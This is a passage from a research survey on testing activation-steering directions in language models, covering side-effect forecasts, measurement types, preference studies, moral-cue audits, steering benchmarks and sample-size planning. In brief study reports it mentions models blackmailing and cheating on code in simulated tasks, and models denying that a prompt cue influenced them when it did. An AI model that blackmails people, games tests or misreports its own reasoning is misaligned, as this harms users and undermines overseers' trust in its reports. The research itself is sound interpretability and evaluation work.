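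Measuring the side effects of one new vector directly takes 1,920 answers, and fitting the forecast takes roughly as many. Running the experiment is therefore better for a single vector, but the forecast could help decide which of hundreds of candidates to test.

### What the forecasts imply for linear directions

Ong and colleagues also looked for the source of the forecast's errors. They replaced W v_i, the predicted change in activations, with the change that steering actually caused. The correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma-3-12B but fell slightly in the other two models, from 0.35 to 0.33 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.35 to 0.34 in Qwen. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the probes.

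They then fitted new weights for each behaviour, using the measured side effects of all the steering vectors except the one being tested. Applying these weights to the actual change in activations raised the correlations to 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70. This takes too much work to be a practical way of forecasting, but it is good evidence that a linear readout can account for much of the average side effect. The weights that best predict side effects apparently differ from those that best recognise a behaviour in ordinary text.

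That success concerns averages over prompts. A fixed linear readout also predicts the same slope on every prompt, but the matrix provides little evidence on this. Ong and colleagues split the Gemma-3-4B results by prompt type and subtracted each pair's average. The remaining differences were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.28 between halves of the data, so it is hard to tell whether a side effect changes between, say, a coding request and an emotional one.

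Low directional agreement can identify behaviours that steer unreliably, but it doesn't show why they do. Braun and colleagues suggest that such a behaviour may have no single direction, or that the training questions may not bring it out consistently. If the questions are the problem, rewriting them should raise the agreement and reduce reversals on the same test prompts. If the behaviour has several directions, sorting the training differences into groups should produce vectors that each steer reliably on their own kind of prompt. If the reversals come from a preference for "Yes", they should occur mainly where "No" is the matching answer, however researchers group the questions.

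## Using behavioural measurement to choose and check interpretability methods

Whether steering appears to work depends partly on how the researcher measures behaviour. In Margolin's silver-trading simulation, the token probabilities hardly differed between gain and loss framing, but in the actual runs the model complied more than twice as often under loss framing. Before testing any direction, a researcher therefore has to decide what behaviour a linear account is supposed to explain.

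### Four kinds of measurement

In a forced choice, a researcher can read the probability of each permitted answer directly. These probabilities have no sampling noise, and they give the log-odds that a linear account makes predictions about. They can also reveal a change in the model's behaviour when its most likely answer stays the same. Suppose steering changes the probabilities a model gives to the answers 1 to 5 on a questionnaire from 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to 5%, 15%, 38%, 25% and 17%. The most likely answer is still 3, but the average answer has risen from 3.00 to 3.34.

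Forced choices may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely. In Raval and colleagues' tests of Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering hardly changed the model's choices but greatly changed the traits expressed in its free text. The two tests covered different traits, which could also explain the gap. Free text is closer to how people use these models, but it has to be graded, usually by another language model that makes its own errors.

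Human ratings show whether readers notice the change. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Diallo's group had 190 people rate texts steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. Steering strength significantly affected the perceived emotion for five of the six, and the text became less coherent above a certain strength. People and judge models can also agree about methods while disagreeing about single answers. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), 23 people rated 296 generated texts, and their ratings ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge model's. In Ong and colleagues' side-effect study, however, the judge and a human rater agreed well enough on only a minority of behaviours.

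Actions in a simulated task, such as trades, blackmail or cheating on code, are the closest to what people worry about. They are also the hardest to interpret, because one action can make another impossible. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude strongly towards anger, blackmail became less common because the model had already exposed the secret it could have used as a threat. These tasks are also slow to run, so researchers often have only a few runs.

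It seems sensible to test the shape of a dose-response curve with probabilities and then check a few strengths in free text or in a task. If the two measurements disagree, the result applies only to the behaviour the researcher measured.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a particularly large disagreement between two measures. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving countries, religions, animal species or policies, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or 1,000 from another. They then fitted utilities to the choices with the same kind of model that Gilg and colleagues used to train their preference probes. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

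They then tested whether a model would write better for an outcome it preferred. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcome, and the majority decided.

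Zhou and Ackerman used the same kinds of task and judging to test three other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

| First text compared with second | Share of comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to do well, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
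| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The second row is a positive control, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. None of the 28 improved significantly for the preferred outcome. That result is weak evidence by itself, because each combination had only 300 comparisons and a strict correction for multiple tests, so a win rate had to reach about 59% to be significant. The pooled interval is more informative and makes an average advantage above about 4 points unlikely.

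Zhou and Ackerman also checked other explanations. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. The result was similar when the models could reason before writing an essay. The models could have written better essays, since the urging easily beat a prompt that the preferred outcome didn't improve on.

They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. That seems right for these tasks, but the experiment tests only one way in which a preference could matter. A model may treat the sponsor's promise as fictional, and it can say which outcome it prefers without believing that either will happen. The last row of the table shows that a promised outcome can affect quality, but training had probably taught the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, so the lower quality could be a partial refusal.

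Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on its task performance. Behaviour may follow the measured preferences more closely when it resembles the choices used to measure them.

A direction fitted to utilities needs a separate test for each kind of behaviour. Steering Gemma along its preference direction changed its choices and refusals, but nobody has shown that it changes the quality of Gemma's work. One could test this by having Gemma write grant abstracts with and without steering, then asking judges to compare them without knowing which were steered.

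### Pushing a moral choice in both directions

A forced choice also needs more than one prompt. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran each choice three times, once without a cue, once with a cue favouring option A, and once with the same cue favouring option B. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by one of the two groups.

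The choices came from dilemmas about which group of people to save, from BBQ (a test of social bias), and from DailyDilemmas (a set of everyday moral conflicts). For the saving dilemmas, the researchers swapped the order of the options and asked each question eight times. They also repeated the runs without cues to measure how much the results vary by chance.

| | Saving dilemmas | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
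|---|---|---|---|
| Average change caused by a cue, percentage points | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average change between two runs without cues | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Neutral cases that responded more to one side | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects opposite to the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The third row shows that a model that splits evenly without a cue can still be easier to move one way than the other. The figure for DailyDilemmas is harder to interpret because the dataset's options represent different values and the meaning of "neutral" is less clear.

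Suppose a model chooses A 50% of the time without a cue, 80% of the time with a cue for A, and 65% of the time with a cue for B. The two cues raise the log-odds of A by 1.39 and 0.62 respectively. Half the difference, 0.38, is the part of the effect that depends on which option the cue favours, and half the sum, 1.00, is the part common to both cues. An experimenter who tried only the cue for A would report that it worked, with an effect of 1.39, although 1.00 of that occurs whichever option the cue favours.

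Cues that backfire could also test what a direction represents. Suppose someone proposes a direction for favouring the young, and a cue in favour of the old makes the model save the young more often. The projection should move towards the young if the direction encodes the model's preference, and towards the old if it encodes what the prompt recommends. Ordinary cues can't separate these explanations, because they shift the model's choice the way they recommend. A researcher would have to pick the backfiring cues on one set of runs and test the direction on another, because otherwise some of the apparent backfiring would be due to chance.

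The models' own explanations are not a substitute for behavioural measurement. After the model chose, Blandfort and colleagues asked it whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its choice and whether that had worked. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. This varied a lot between models. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of the backfires. DeepSeek had only a few, and in 92% of those on the saving dilemmas it said the cue had affected its choice.

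When the models reasoned, appeals to emotion and to the user's preference had less effect, while worked examples had much more. A direction that passes its tests with reasoning switched off therefore needs to be tested again with it switched on.

### Comparing steering with human traits

Researchers can also check whether steering changes many behaviours in the pattern seen in people. For example, lonelier people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. If the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction represent these traits as they occur in people, steering a model towards loneliness should also lower the life satisfaction it reports.

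Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to questionnaires covering 16 traits. They gave Llama 8B a student's answers, recorded its activations at layer 16, and fitted a ridge regression for each trait. They then steered along each regression's weights and measured how much the average answer to every trait's questions changed, which gave a 16 × 16 matrix of effects.

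Some traits may change no matter which trait is steered, as Ong and colleagues found for other behaviours. Hsu and colleagues therefore subtracted from each entry in the matrix its row and column averages and added back the overall average, which leaves only the effects specific to a pair of traits. The correlation between the resulting matrix and the matrix of the students' correlations was 0.28 (p = 0.009, tested by repeatedly shuffling the trait labels).

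Another run used contrastive directions, each of which is the mean difference between activations under high and low scores for a trait. Only nine were reliable enough to use, and the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.22).

These correlations are too uncertain to establish that regression directions steer human-like traits better. The larger matrix has 120 pairs of traits and the smaller one has 36, so a correlation of the same size is much harder to detect in the smaller one. Even if all the pairs were independent, which they aren't, a gap as large as the one between 0.28 and 0.14 would arise by chance almost half the time. A fair comparison would use the same nine traits for both methods and put a confidence interval on the difference. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory, and a separate run on the same model gave a weaker result.

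In the same model, the cosines between the contrastive directions correlated at 0.37 with the students' trait correlations. The directions therefore had a somewhat human-like arrangement, but there was no clear evidence that steering along them had human-like effects. A researcher who measured only the angles would not have discovered that this evidence was lacking.

The study also shows that the form of the answers can change the result considerably. Hsu and colleagues compared the correlations between traits in nine models with those among the students. A slope of 1 means that the correlations are equally strong. Predictions from a probe gave an average slope of 1.60, which looks like a strong exaggeration of the human pattern. Rounding the same predictions to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire, reduced the slope to 0.71. The models' own most likely answers gave a slope of 1.01.

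Part of the 1.60 came from the probing method. When Hsu and colleagues applied the method to artificial data with known correlations, it recovered them almost exactly when there was little noise, but gave a slope of about 1.5 when there was a lot. More projects could run this check, since it takes little effort and finds errors in the analysis before anyone interprets the model.

### Steering and scalar words

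Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, looked for a different human-like pattern. People who hear "some pets sleep in the sun" usually infer that not all of them do, but people who hear "warm" rarely infer "not hot". Cho took 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words from earlier experiments, which had measured how strongly various words lead people to make this inference, and sorted them into five grades.

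For each pair, one sentence contained the weaker word, another the stronger word, and a third the negation of the stronger word. Cho computed a single direction from the stronger-word sentences to the negated ones and added multiples of it to the activations for the weaker-word sentences. An inference counted as present if the resulting activations had a higher cosine similarity with the negated sentence than with the stronger-word sentence.

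With the same steering strength for every pair, the inference became much more common in all four models, but the ranking of the pairs no longer matched the ranking without steering (rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). When pairs with a higher grade got stronger steering, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models represent the graded differences and that steering can recover them.

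The evidence for this is weak, because the grades determined the steering strengths. Steering higher-graded pairs more strongly will tend to give them higher results, whatever the model represents. The correlations also compare the steered results with the unsteered ones, not directly with human judgements. They could mean that the unsteered preferences already matched the human grades a little, which one could check without any steering. A useful control would assign the five strengths to the pairs at random.

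The failure of equal steering isn't evidence against a linear account either. Adding 6 to the log-odds raises one pair from 2% to 89% and another from 10% to 98%. The order stays the same, but both rates are now close to 100%, where noise can easily hide the difference. Weaker steering would leave more room for the difference to show.

Cho also measured the outcome in stored activations rather than in what a model wrote or chose. Cho changed some stored activations and compared them with others, so the later layers never processed the change. To compare the model with people, one would steer it while it runs, using one moderate strength for all the pairs, and ask whether the speaker meant "not all". One could then compare the probability of "yes" with the human rates.

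### Benchmarks of steering and prompting

The usual alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. According to its full title, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested steering on Gemma-2-9B with topics from Stack Exchange forums, and its title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

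In AxBench, a judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is 0, the combined score is 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, slightly less than their ordinary average of 1.33. Because the formula is applied to each answer separately, a method can't get a good score by producing fluent text in half its answers and the concept in the other half.

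AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness, and covers 23 methods in two Gemma-2 models. The table gives some of its results for the 2-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column gives the share of the overall score gain that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

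| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR is the version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that steers at all layers, with a different strength for each token. It beats prompting on AxBench's own score but reduces relevance and fluency more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* averaged eleven side effects and found that no activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt without causing more side effects. The average weights all eleven equally, so a user who cares mostly about one of them could reach a different conclusion.

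The low score for the mean difference may partly reflect the choice of layer. Every method that steers at a single layer used layer 20, which was also the layer used in the original work on three of the learned methods. That may not be the best layer for a mean difference. The mean difference also kept a relatively large share of its effect when there were few training examples, which the table doesn't show.

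Xenos and colleagues get a different ranking on other tasks. Their method starts from a mean difference and keeps only the part along which the target concept varies more than other concepts. These are their scores for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench is scored from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
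| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Their method | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting does best only on AxBench, and on the other benchmarks even the plain mean difference does better. But the prompt was a short fixed instruction, whereas the steering methods' settings were tuned for each concept on the evaluation prompts. On TruthfulQA, the prompt made the model perform worse than it did with no prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a prompt written for the concept did clearly better than a fixed one, so a better prompt might have reduced the gap here too.

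These benchmarks compare ways of controlling a model, and a linear account can be true even if prompting controls the model better. The benchmarks are more useful for finding faults in a direction. Xenos and colleagues computed directions for ten AxBench concepts twice, once from examples on a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the AxBench score of an ordinary mean-based direction fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the planted topic. Their filtered direction had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic and kept 88% of its score. The drop in the ordinary direction's score showed a problem with the examples, and the researchers could confirm the cause because they had planted the topic themselves.

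### A test protocol

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction at some layer of a model represents formality, and tests the claim by asking the model to choose between a formal and an informal ending for a letter. Without steering, the model chooses each ending half the time. A convincing test could go as follows.

1. State the predicted curve and the result that would refute it. The researcher might predict that each push of 5% of the activation's length adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so that the formal ending is chosen 60% of the time at +5%, 69% at +10%, 40% at −5% and 31% at −10%. If the fall at −5% is less than 5 points and its confidence interval excludes 10, the prediction has failed. An interval that includes both 0 and 10 settles nothing.
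2. Choose the layer, the tokens and the strengths on separate prompts. This is also the time to run a positive control and to find the range in which the text stays coherent. After that, the settings stay fixed.
3. Use both signs and several random directions, at the same length or the same side effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes another useful control, a mean difference computed after dividing the training texts at random. The two halves then differ only by chance, so the resulting vector has no systematic link to the concept.
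4. Vary the framing. The researcher should swap the order of the endings, change the model's role, and put the question after an unrelated conversation. A pair of cues for and against formality would show whether the model was equally easy to move both ways before any steering.
5. Count the invalid answers. If steering leaves 60 valid answers out of 100 and 36 of them are formal, the rate is 60% of the valid answers. Depending on what the other 40 would have been, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76%.
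6. Analyse the results by prompt. The researcher should compute the change for each prompt, average these changes, and report how many prompts moved the wrong way.

### How many prompts a test needs

A common standard is 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. For two separate groups of independent answers, with a 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

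n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% therefore requires 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 answers per condition. The cheating experiment on Gemma-2-2B had 30 to 50 per condition, enough to detect a rise from 50% to roughly 80%.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent. If a letter to a judge is more likely to get a formal ending than a letter to a friend, ten answers about the judge tell us less than answers to ten different letters would. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the total has to be larger by a factor of

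1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten answers with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The experiment then needs about 1,420 answers per condition, from 142 prompts.

| Answers per prompt | Answers per condition | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 850 | 169 |
| 10 | 1,420 | 142 |
| 50 | 6,040 | 121 |

Increasing the answers per prompt from 10 to 50 reduces the number of prompts needed by only 21, while requiring more than four times as many answers in total. At least about 115 prompts are needed however many answers are sampled for each, so writing new prompts is usually better than sampling the old ones again.

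These figures assume different prompts in the two conditions. In a paired design, the researcher uses the same prompts with and without steering and analyses the change for each one. A letter to a judge then raises the formal rate in both conditions, and much of its influence cancels out. If r is the correlation between the prompts' true rates with and without steering, the number of prompts is about

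385 × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m]

With r = 0 this gives 142 prompts again. With r = 0.8 it gives 50 prompts, or 500 answers per condition instead of 1,420. If steering changed every prompt's rate by the same amount, r would be 1 and 27 prompts would be enough.

Planning for 27 would be risky because r falls as prompts differ more in their response, and Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of test questions the wrong way. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of r, and it is safer to plan for a value somewhat below that estimate.

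Reading token probabilities saves more, because it removes the noise from sampling answers. The term (1 − ρ)/m disappears, and with r = 0.8 the experiment needs about 23 prompts. But a result from 23 prompts applies only to prompts like those, and a few unusual letters could change it. Researchers need many more prompts to learn how often the effect reverses, or whether it holds under a new framing, than to estimate the average effect.
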